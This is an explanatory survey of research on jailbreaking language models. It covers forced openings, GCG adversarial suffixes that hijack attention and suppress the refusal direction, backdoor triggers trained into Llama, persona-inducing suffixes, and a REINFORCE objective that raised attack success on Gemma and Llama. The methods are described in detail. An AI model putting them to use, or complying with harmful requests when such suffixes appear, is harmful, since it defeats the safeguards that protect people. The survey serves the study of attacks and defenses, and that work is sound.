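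An experiment with harmless preferences suggests that a model is more likely to abandon a forced opening when it has room to reconsider. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always made the same choice. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the forced choice in 48.6% of cases when the inserted text was a train of thought that broke off in midsentence. When the text was the first 25 or so words of the answer, the published figures imply that Claude did so in only 12% to 19% of cases.

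Claude may have resisted the forced thoughts more often because it could keep thinking before committing to an answer. However, the researchers turned off its built-in reasoning for both tests and had to put the forced thoughts in a visible section of the reply. All eight models they tested resisted much more often when the inserted text went against their usual preference than when it agreed with it. A forced opening is therefore more likely to fail if it contradicts a stable trait, as the opening words of a new persona often would.

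A model can also reason after a forced opening, even with its reasoning mode off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that, with this mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning steps in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions.

Forcing the opening of a model's reasoning can have as strong an effect as forcing the opening of a reply in a model that answers directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests for which different reasoning led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, starting with a sentence about trying to work out how someone might commit the crime gave an average compliance score of 0.98, while starting with a sentence noting that someone was asking how to commit it gave a score of zero in all 15 attempts. Another sentence that began with "trying to figure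 out" scored only 0.18, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four open models rarely changed whether they would refuse a request after the first fifth of their reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each. Even at the first cut, the answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse. The request itself, rather than the early reasoning, may have determined the outcome. A simple classifier could already predict the outcome from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests.

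A model that can recognize a bad start may still fail to recover from it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked to, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models were often more easily distracted than smaller models by short irrelevant thoughts.

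Defenders can use the same sensitivity to early text. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes a program that monitors a model's reasoning and inserts "Wait, think safely" when it turns unsafe. On one set of attacks against LlamaV-o1, a model that reads images and text, this cut the success rate from 63% to 6%. Inserting the phrase in the first one to three steps of reasoning was usually enough to redirect the rest of the reply.

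## What do optimized suffixes change inside the model?

Suppose a search finds a suffix that makes a chat model begin its reply with "Ahoy, I am a sailor". The suffix may have led the model to enact a sailor, weakened whatever normally keeps it answering as the assistant, or made those few words likely and changed little else. The reply can look the same in each case, so researchers have examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token in every layer.

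Most of this work concerns harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. A suffix that prevents the refusal therefore has a clear effect that researchers can trace.

### Where the suffix acts

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. Each run optimized a suffix on one harmful request, with the usual agreeing opening as the target. They then added every suffix to 741 harmful requests, which gave almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

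Even when a researcher had prefilled the opening, many of the suffixes made attacks succeed more often than a filler suffix of exclamation marks did. So these suffixes also changed how the model continued after the opening, which the loss had never rewarded.

To find out where this effect arises, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked parts of the model's attention, the only mechanism that carries information from one token to another. In a chat prompt, the suffix comes just before the last tokens of the chat template, which end the user's turn and open the reply. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Cutting the suffix off from the template tokens made nearly every attack fail, even though information from the suffix could still reach the reply directly. Attacks failed only occasionally when the suffix was cut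 off from the reply's agreeing opening.

The researchers tested whether the blocked attacks failed only because the model no longer began by agreeing. When they forced the reply to start with "Sure" or with meaningless tokens, the blocked attacks still failed almost every time. When they prefilled the whole opening, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had worked, for most suffixes. Some attacks survived, so the opening accounts for only part of the effect.

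The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other a suffix that failed. The researchers copied the output of the attention layers at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the failed prompt then succeeded, even though its text hadn't changed. Also copying the output at the first few tokens of the reply helped only slightly more.

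Most of the suffix's effect is therefore in place before the model writes its first word. This finding doesn't yet favor one explanation over another, because an ordinary instruction to play a sailor could also act through the template tokens.

### Crowding out the request

At each token, the output of an attention layer is a sum of contributions from that token and the ones before it. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the output at the last template token came from the suffix. For any group of tokens, their score is:

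share = (group's contribution · total output) / (total output · total output)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the remaining tokens (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), and its dot product with itself is 20. The suffix's share is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20, or 0.7. The request's share is 0.1, and the remaining tokens' share is 0.2. The shares always add up to 1, so a larger share for the suffix leaves less for the request and the remaining tokens.

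Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with several other texts added to the same 30 harmful requests, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, a demand to start with a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded that the response start by agreeing. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other texts. In one example, the request's share began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. They call this effect hijacking.

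A demand for a greeting also changes how a reply begins, but it displaces the request less than a GCG suffix does. A plain instruction to play a character might behave more like the greeting demand than like the suffix, but this is a guess because none of the comparison texts described a character.

Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests. At layer 20, the rank correlation between the two across 350 suffixes was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The pattern held even when the researchers measured the share only on prompts the model refused. So two suffixes could both end in refusal but differ inside the model in a way that helped predict how well each would work on other requests.

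Another experiment supports the idea that the large share causes the attacks to succeed, which a correlation alone can't show. Among the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, the researchers reduced the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. The table shows the effect on a set of GCG attacks.

| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
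| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test fell by at most 2.2 points. The mechanism isn't unique to Gemma, although most of the detailed analysis used that model.

The share measures only how much the suffix contributes to the attention output. A suffix with a high share could be adding signs of a new character, or something meaningless that simply outweighs the request.

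### The refusal direction

One thing that the suffix could drown out is the signal that leads to a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a signal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the average activations:

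r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. This candidate is the refusal direction, r.

To test it, they first removed it. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, the part of an activation x that lies along it is (r̂ · x) r̂, and subtracting that part gives:

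x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose x is (2, 1) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2, so the program subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues removed the r̂ component at every token and layer, after which the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests.

They then used r as a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to push its behavior toward a trait. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

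Removing the direction had little other effect. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the models' chat personality stayed the same. If that holds up, a model can stop refusing and remain the same character, so complying with a harmful request is poor evidence that its persona has changed.

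Arditi and colleagues then studied how one GCG-style suffix affected this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for requests alone or with a random suffix. With the optimized suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

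The researchers traced this to the model's attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. With the suffix present, their attention shifted to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

This fits the findings of Ben-Tov and colleagues. The suffix draws attention away from the request, the refusal signal weakens, and the model responds much as it would to a harmless request. In this account the model doesn't take on a new character. This is closer to the view of Marks and colleagues that such strings exploit something like a software bug while the model keeps enacting the Assistant.

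The evidence for the middle step is limited, since it comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that r may represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal. They also note a conflict with *Representation Engineering* (2023), which reported that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, because a suffix might then disrupt only refusal.

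The refusal direction also can't explain a suffix that makes a model call itself a sailor when asked for the capital of France, since the model wouldn't normally refuse that question. The nearest equivalent would be a direction that tracks the default character, such as the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues describe.

### Suffixes that carry a style

Some suffixes do more than suppress a refusal. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a suffix can carry a feature, a recognizable property that it gives to replies on any subject. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless prompts either as poems or as numbered points, then searched for one suffix per format that would make a chat model produce those answers. Their method adjusted free vectors by gradient descent, with a penalty for distance from real tokens, and rounded the result to text.

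They tested each suffix on 500 harmless and 520 harmful prompts. The table shows how often people judged the replies to harmless prompts correctly formatted, and how often GPT-4 judged the attacks with harmful prompts successful.

| Model | Format | Harmless replies in the format | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Numbered points | 86.8% | 67.8% |
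| Mistral-7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Numbered points | 88.6% | 88.3% |

GPT-4 also judged the formats and mostly agreed with the human judges, but it found numbered points in only 38.4% of the Mistral replies, so that figure is uncertain.

On Llama-2, the poem suffix changed the style of most harmless replies but never produced a successful attack, so a suffix can impose a style while leaving refusals intact. The suffix for numbered points did bypass refusals, even though the search had used only harmless examples. Fine-tuning GPT-4o showed the same contrast. It complied with 72.7% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 harmless answers written as numbered points, and with 4.9% after training on poems.

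Zhao and colleagues also optimized suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then added them to harmless prompts to see whether the replies had anything in common. One text suffix produced bullet points in about 78% of replies. The researchers suspect that the search picked up this format because harmful answers often consist of step-by-step instructions. Some suffixes made of free vectors made replies repetitive or steered them toward basic programming.

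Another suffix gave replies the style of a story, which is the closest any of them came to a character. But it did so in only 24% to 29% of replies, and it consisted of free vectors rather than text. The researchers found no recognizable feature in many other suffixes.

Comparing the final activations for a prompt with a suffix to those for the prompt alone and the suffix alone shows how strongly the suffix controlled the model. For two free-vector suffixes optimized on harmful data, the correlation was above 0.8 with the suffix alone and below 0.3 with the prompt alone. For the harmless poem suffix on Llama-2, the correlation with a harmful prompt alone was 0.95. As in the attention results, the suffixes that got past refusals largely displaced the request, while the poem suffix didn't.

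Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, also found suffixes that produced the same layout in answers to different questions, although their loss gave extra weight to the tokens that set the layout.

A style that persists across hundreds of unrelated questions is much more than a forced opening, and style is part of a persona. But an assistant that answers in verse may still have the same values and call itself an assistant. Zhao and colleagues measured format and harmfulness, so their results don't show whether a text suffix could also change the model's values or how it describes itself.

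### What unreadable prompts contain

Optimized prompts may look like nonsense and still contain useful cues, such as words associated with the source of the target text. Cherepanova and Zou optimized 20-token prompts to produce chosen sentences. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target, and prompts that shared more tokens with it weren't significantly more successful. But prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", words that never appeared in those sentences, and prompts for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title".

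One failed prompt shows how such cues can work. The target sentence described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B reproduced the sentence as far as the word "Russian", then named a different band and described the album's release. The prompt had conveyed the subject and the kind of article, but not the exact wording.

For Llama-2-7B, the unreadable optimized prompts worked better than a plain instruction to repeat the sentence. On Wikipedia sentences, the average loss per token was 0.60 with the optimized prompts and 1.9 with the instruction. For Vicuna-7B, the instruction worked better, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.26 for the optimized prompts.

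The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and removing all the punctuation made 97% fail. A description of a character would normally still work without its punctuation. However, the test counted only exact copies of the target as successes, so a prompt that still led the model to the right subject would have counted as a failure. The changes may have disrupted the exact wording of the output more than the prompt's cues about the subject.

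Cherepanova and Zou also plotted the model's activations at the last token of each prompt. Optimized prompts, natural prompts and random tokens formed separate clusters. Such plots reduce thousands of numbers to two, so the distances in them can be misleading.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made a more direct comparison, using pairs of prompts with similar effects. They started from a natural prompt, sampled several continuations from the model, and used GCG to find an unreadable prompt that made the same continuations likely. For a natural prompt n, an optimized prompt p and a continuation d, the search minimizes:

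average over the continuations of [ln p(d | n) − ln p(d | p)]

They did this for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell the optimized prompts from the natural ones with high accuracy, using only a few activations at the last token. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones, even though Cherepanova and Zou had found that those two types formed separate clusters.

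Melamed and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the chat models, the predictions for the two prompts in a pair were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few, so the models reached similar outputs through different intermediate predictions.

The match between outputs was loose, though. The researchers kept pairs with a score of up to 10, and at that score a typical continuation is about 22,000 times less likely after the optimized prompt than after the natural one. For a 50-token continuation, that is a factor of about 1.2 per token. The activations that distinguished the prompts may also not have been the ones that mattered to the output, since setting them to zero generally hurt the optimized prompts no more than the natural ones.

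### Similar replies, different activations

A June 2026 experiment in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared a GCG suffix with two backdoor triggers that produced nearly the same reply. A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained either a made-up word or a long random string. They also found a suffix that made the same model comply without further training.

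For each request, they measured how the trigger or suffix changed the activations at the last token:

change = activation with the trigger or suffix − activation without it

They then compared the directions of these changes by cosine similarity. To rule out differences caused only by different replies, they selected 16 requests for which all three replies were close in meaning. Even for these requests, the changes from the two triggers were closer in direction to each other than to the change from the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers.

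The two triggers led to clearly different replies for only four of the 99 requests the researchers tested. In one case, the first trigger produced a prose description and the second produced computer code. On these four requests, the triggers still changed the activations in similar directions, particularly in the middle and later layers. The similarity of the replies therefore didn't reliably indicate how similar the internal changes were.

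The samples are very small, and the comparison favors the triggers. Iwahana and colleagues had trained both triggers into the model together, with the same kind of answers, while the model had no such training on the suffix. The triggers also appeared at random places in the request, while the suffix came at the end, which could explain some of the difference.

Another of their experiments suggests that internal similarity can have practical consequences. They took a model with a backdoor that responded to the random string, added a second backdoor that responded to the made-up word, then trained the model to refuse when the made-up word appeared. The random string's success rate fell from 84% to 1%, although the refusal training never included it. Ordinary training on refusals reduced the rate only to 58%. When the second backdoor instead made the model insult the user, removing that backdoor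 barely affected the first one. The suffix would allow a sharper test because its replies are similar to those the triggers produce, but it changes the activations differently. If the internal change is what matters, the same training should weaken the suffix less.

The same words can come from different internal states. If a model writes "I am a sailor" both after an optimized suffix and after a plain instruction to play a sailor, the matching text doesn't show that the suffix produced the same character as the instruction.

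Different activations don't prove that the characters differ, either. The same instruction to play a sailor, written in English and in French, would produce different activations, at least in some layers, but could lead to the same behavior. A more informative test would compare the suffix's effect on activations with the effects of two plain instructions, one to play the sailor and one to repeat the sentence. If the suffix changed the activations much as the instruction to repeat did, it would probably have forced only the words. If its effect were closer to that of the instruction to play the sailor, there would be some reason to expect the model to answer other questions as a sailor would.

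## What happened when researchers optimized a suffix for a personality?

In *P4*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to searching directly for a character. They optimized suffixes to make four small chat models sound neurotic, extraverted or agreeable, and a classifier recognized the intended trait in about 78% of replies. But the search also pushed the models to begin by naming the trait, so that figure is hard to interpret.

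### Answers written in character

The training data came from *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses three of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality: neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood), extraversion (sociability and excitement), and agreeableness (cooperation and concern for others).

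Mao and colleagues had GPT-4 write opinions on 2,000 topics in the voice of someone with each trait. On the French city of Arras, the neurotic opinion is that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. The extraverted one recommends a visit, and the agreeable one draws a moral lesson from the city's history. The opinions average about 42 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues searched for a separate 20-token suffix for each trait and each model. The dataset has 1,600 topics for training and 200 others for testing, so a suffix can't do well just by encoding what to say about the training topics.

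### One suffix for many topics

The search works much like Zou and colleagues' search for a universal suffix, with gradients summed over 25 examples at a time. A swap that would help on the Arras example but hurt on the bread and Coldplay examples gets a poor total. Each search tests 512 swaps on 25 examples at each of 1,000 steps, for a total of 12.8 million evaluations.

Before searching, Zhang and colleagues cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to 4,096. They added each token v to a sample of questions by itself and measured how much it helped:

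score(v) = average loss without v − average loss with v

The researchers kept only the highest-scoring tokens, which reduced the possible single-token swaps at each step from about 640,000 to 81,920. Searching larger vocabularies took longer and did not significantly improve accuracy. However, the filter can discard tokens that help only in combination. It also favors tokens that resemble the target's wording, including the trait's name if the target contains it.

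### Why the targets begin with a self-description

Zhang and colleagues report that optimizing a suffix directly on the in-character answers was difficult, though they give no figures for those attempts. Because the first words of a reply strongly influence the rest, they began each target answer with a self-description such as "As a neurotic person".

The researchers don't explain the difficulty, but it may come from the loss. Each target is only one of many possible neurotic opinions about a topic such as Arras. Many of its words are about the topic, and a suffix shared across topics can do little to help the model predict them.

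Suppose a 42-token answer has a loss of 2 per token, 84 in total, and only five of its words reveal the character. A suffix that made each of those five words e (about 2.7) times as likely would lower the loss by 5, or 6%. Now suppose a five-token self-description comes first, with a starting loss of 5 per token. Making it almost certain would lower the loss by nearly 25. Openings are also similar across topics, so their gradients would tend to align across examples. The search could then lower the loss mostly by making the opening more likely, and do little about the answer.

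Even a suffix that did make the GPT-4 answers more likely might not have made the model reply in character more often. Mao and colleagues compared a handwritten prompt with MEND, a method that edits a model's weights, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On a measure based on the likelihood of the GPT-4 answers, MEND scored 48.6 and the prompt 35.3. But when the model wrote its own opinions, the classifier found the intended trait in 30% of them with MEND and 68.5% with the prompt.

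Whole texts can still be workable targets. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes using 100 documents to optimize unreadable prompts to match the effect of a natural prompt. They matched it more closely than a prompt that GPT-4 reconstructed from the same documents. Zhao and colleagues' poem suffix also came from a search that used complete answers as targets. But verse affects the layout of every line, while a personality may show in only a few words. The target model's own answers, written under a good instruction to play the character, might have been easier to force than GPT-4's.

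### How well the suffixes worked

Zhang and colleagues compared the suffixes with three kinds of readable prompt: a one-line instruction such as "Respond with an extraversion personality", an instruction to start with the self-description, and three sample answers. The table shows how often the classifier found the intended trait, averaged over the three traits.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to start with the phrase | Sample answers | Optimized suffix |
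|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 36.7% | 32.7% | not reported | 62.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 38.7% | 62.7% | 60.7% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.0% | 59.0% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.0% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 82.7% |
| Reported average | 35.1% | 54.1% | 65.5% | 77.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 79.9% for the suffixes, but its detailed results support the 77.9% in the main text. The average for sample answers leaves out TinyLlama. On the other three models, the suffixes averaged 83.2%. Fine-tuning the models on the in-character answers worked better still, at about 97%.

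The plain instruction was a weak comparison. The classifier appears to assign one of the three traits to every reply, so a model that ignored the instruction would average 33%, close to the 35.1% in the table. Mao and colleagues' more carefully designed prompt scored 68.5% on Llama-2-7B and 67.0% on Llama-2-13B with the same kind of classifier. The suffixes' advantage over a good instruction is therefore probably closer to 15 points than 43.

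The results also depend on the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the replies fit each trait, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and trait | Classifier, plain instruction | Classifier, suffix | GPT-4, plain instruction | GPT-4, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, extraverted | 24% | 80% | 4.77 | 4.83 |
| Llama-2-13B, extraverted | 22% | 91% | 4.84 | 4.76 |
| Vicuna-7B, neurotic | 12% | 97% | 2.75 | 4.20 |

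GPT-4 rated both Llama models as extraverted with the plain instruction alone, and adding the suffix barely changed its ratings. The classifier had learned the traits from opinions GPT-4 wrote, so it may have missed extraversion expressed in a different style. Both GPT-4 and the classifier found a large improvement on neuroticism for Vicuna.

### The trait's name in the suffix

The suffixes look garbled but contain recognizable pieces of the trait names. The paper prints 12 of them, one for each model and trait. All four for extraversion contain "extraver" or "extrover", all four for agreeableness contain "agree", and 11 of the 12 contain some form of "person". They read like corrupted instructions to begin "As an extraverted person".

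This may help explain why the suffixes also worked on other models. The table shows the average accuracy for suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B and then used on those models.

| Model tested | Plain instruction | Sample answers | Llama-2-7B's suffixes | Suffixes optimized on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 41.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.0% | 71.7% | 65.7% | 84.0% |
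| GPT-4 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 77.6% | none |

On the two open models, the borrowed suffixes easily beat the plain instruction but not the sample answers. For extraversion on Vicuna, the borrowed suffix also beat the one optimized on Vicuna itself, 72% to 65%. On GPT-4, the plain instruction did better overall, although the suffix scored higher on agreeableness, 89% to 73%. A garbled suffix may add little for a model that already follows instructions well. GPT-4 also had an advantage on this test because it wrote the answers used to train the classifier.

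### Did the suffix change more than the opening?

An instruction to start with the self-description scored 54.1%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to models not always following it. The suffix may therefore work mainly by producing the same opening more reliably. The paper doesn't report how often either method produced the opening, but it attributes a slight drop in the diversity of the larger models' replies to their "rigid start", which suggests that the opening was common.

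Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that prefills the self-description without the suffix, which would have separated the two effects. If those replies had also scored about 78%, the suffix would have had no effect beyond producing the opening. If they had scored 60%, the remaining 18 points would have come from the suffix's effect on later words or from differences in the openings.

The researchers compared the model's word choices with and without the suffix. For each token the model wrote with the suffix present, they removed the suffix, kept the question and the reply up to that point, and checked how highly the model ranked the same token. They counted a token as shifted if it ranked below third.

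Suppose the reply so far is "As a neurotic person, I find Arras" and the next word is "overwhelming". If "overwhelming" ranks ninth without the suffix, the suffix has changed the continuation even with the same opening. If it ranks second, the question and the opening are enough to make it likely.

Words related to the target trait shifted often, and the trait names were among the most frequent. But those names probably came mostly from the forced openings, and the published word clouds combine all positions in the reply. The word clouds also show only words the researchers considered relevant to personality. Counting shifts after the opening, without the trait names, would show much more clearly whether the suffix made the rest of the answer more neurotic.

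The trait names may also have raised the scores directly. One example reply in the paper begins "My extraverted self is absolutely thrilled", which names the trait and displays it. The classifier could respond to either, and so could GPT-4, because its rating instructions included "extraverted" in a list of adjectives describing an extraverted person. Removing the self-description before scoring each reply would have addressed this, but the paper reports no such test.

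The scores probably don't come entirely from the label, though. The classifier had learned from opinions that express a trait through their content, such as enthusiasm for a concert or worry about a crowd. GPT-4 also rated the suffixes higher on average (4.25) than the instruction to start with the phrase (4.00). Most likely, the models often stayed in character after the opening, at least for the length of a short opinion.

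This result goes beyond forcing a phrase, but the questions all asked for an opinion on a city, a band or a food, which makes a personality easy to express. A neurotic persona should also affect how the model plans a trip, reacts to criticism or describes itself without a cue, but the study didn't test any of these.

### Emotions in a conversation

Zhang and colleagues also optimized a suffix for each of four emotions (joy, surprise, disgust and sadness) and tested them in multi-turn conversations. A separate component predicted which emotion suited the conversation, and the program added the matching suffix before the model replied. GPT-4 rated these replies above the model's ordinary ones for all four emotions, with an average improvement of more than 26.7%.

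The result combines the effect of the suffix with that of choosing a suitable emotion. The judging instructions were also inconsistent, because the researchers first asked GPT-4 which reply better matched the target emotion, then told it to base its verdict on which reply was less harmful. Above all, the researchers didn't remove the suffix after one reply and continue the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether any change would last without it.

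### Other searches for traits

No later study appears to have used a fixed in-character text to find a suffix for a personality. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (Ju, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset but changed the model's activations instead of searching for tokens. Before P4, *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020) described triggers that made the small GPT-2 write more or less negatively about particular demographic groups. Those triggers changed the attitude expressed toward a subject rather than a whole character.

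Two experiments from 2026 come closer, though both used a fixed target mainly as a comparison for activation-based methods. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent for Interpretable Persona Control*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) tried to reduce three unwanted tendencies: agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, giving false answers, and preferring short-term rewards. Their GCG baseline directly optimized the probabilities of answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each model preferred the unwanted answer.

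| Tendency | Model | No added prompt | Handwritten prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.0% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 82.0% | 80.0% | 58.7% |
| False answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 50.7% | 47.0% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.0% | 34.8% | 45.1% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 58.0% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| Short-term rewards | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
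| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 58.0% | 38.0% | 51.5% |

GCG did much better than the handwritten prompt at reducing agreement on Llama and Gemma, but worse in all three tests on Qwen. Averaged over the whole table, it was only about two points better.

Two-choice questions are also a poor test of character. In the questions about agreement, the unwanted answer was often labeled "(A)". Saini and colleagues found that some of their optimized prompts, mostly from one of the activation-based methods, contained the letter "b", apparently because it made the model more likely to choose "(B)". This effect, which they call token priming, can lower the measured rate of agreement without making the model more willing to disagree with a user in conversation. They treat 50% as the ideal score for agreement, but a model that picked answers at random would also score 50%.

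Akar used GCG to optimize a separate suffix for each of 30 English prompts, with a German opening that means "Here is my answer in German:" as the target. A language detector classified the replies as German for 36.7% of the prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. Matching the activations of a model steered toward German raised these rates to 86.7% and 96.7%.

German is much easier to detect reliably than neuroticism, and the detector examined the reply rather than the model's description of it. But Akar doesn't report how often the forced opening appeared. Gemma's low rate could mean that the search usually failed to force the opening, or that the model announced an answer in German and then wrote in English. Akar also tried only one opening and suggests testing others.

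## Do objectives other than a fixed string come closer to measuring behaviour?

A search can score whole replies instead of only their opening words, or it can compare the model's activations with a direction linked to a trait. Both approaches take in more of the model's behaviour than a fixed string does. But the search then depends on that direction or on the judge that scores the replies, and it can score well on either without producing the trait.

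### Scoring the replies a model writes

In the earlier sailor example, the suffix with the lower token-forcing loss kept the model in character in 9.5% of replies, while the other did so in 48%. If a judge instead gives each reply a reward of 1 for staying in character and 0 otherwise, the average rewards are 0.095 and 0.48, so a search for the highest average would choose the second suffix.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used this average as the objective:

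maximize Σ p(y | prompt, suffix) × R(y)

The sum is over every possible reply y, and R(y) is the reward for y. If R(y) accurately estimates the probability that y has the desired property, the sum is the probability that the model's reply will have it.

Token forcing is a special case of this objective in which R(y) is 1 if the reply begins with the target string and 0 otherwise, so the text after the target doesn't affect the score. The sum is then the probability of the target, and maximizing it is the same as minimizing the token-forcing loss.

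Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) also needs a gradient, and no program can list every reply. But the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of ln p(y), which gives:

gradient of the objective = Σ p(y) × R(y) × gradient of ln p(y)

This is an average over the model's own replies, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few. The method, REINFORCE (1992), needs only the judge's scores, not a gradient through the judge.

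An estimate from a few samples is noisy. To reduce the noise, Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out estimate, which subtracts the average reward of the other replies from each reply's reward.

| Rest of the reply | Reward | Average reward of the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a sailor's voice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the opening back and answers normally | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

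The search is for tokens that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely, with each of those two weighted half as much as the first. The weights add up to zero, so the opening that all three replies share cancels out of the gradient, and only the text after it has an effect.

If all three replies had scored 0, every weight would be 0 and the search would have no gradient to follow. Geisler and colleagues therefore include an imaginary extra reply with a reward of 0.1 in each average. In the example, the weights become 0.97, −0.37 and −0.37. When every reply fails, each gets a small negative weight, so the search moves away from all of them.

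### A search with four replies

Early in a search, almost none of the model's replies have the desired property, so random samples rarely help. Geisler and colleagues use up to four selected replies at each step:

- the usual agreeing opening, continued by the model
- the model's greedy reply
- one random sample
- the most likely successful reply found so far, if there is one.

They also give the agreeing opening a reward of at least 0.5, whatever the judge's score, so a string written in advance still guides the search at the start.

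The rest of the step resembles ordinary GCG and tests 512 altered suffixes. Sampling new replies for each one would take far too long, so the program reuses the same replies and weights and calculates how each suffix changes the replies' probabilities.

In one run on Llama 3, a random sample succeeded at step 7 and the greedy reply at step 17. After that, the agreeing opening that had guided the search at the start became less likely again.

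### How much the new objective helped

On Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary GCG found a suffix that gave the agreeing opening a probability above 60%, but the model then continued harmlessly. The new objective produced a suffix that got a harmful answer. The table shows success rates on 200 harmful requests, as scored by HarmBench's judge.

| Model | Fixed string | Sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
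| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
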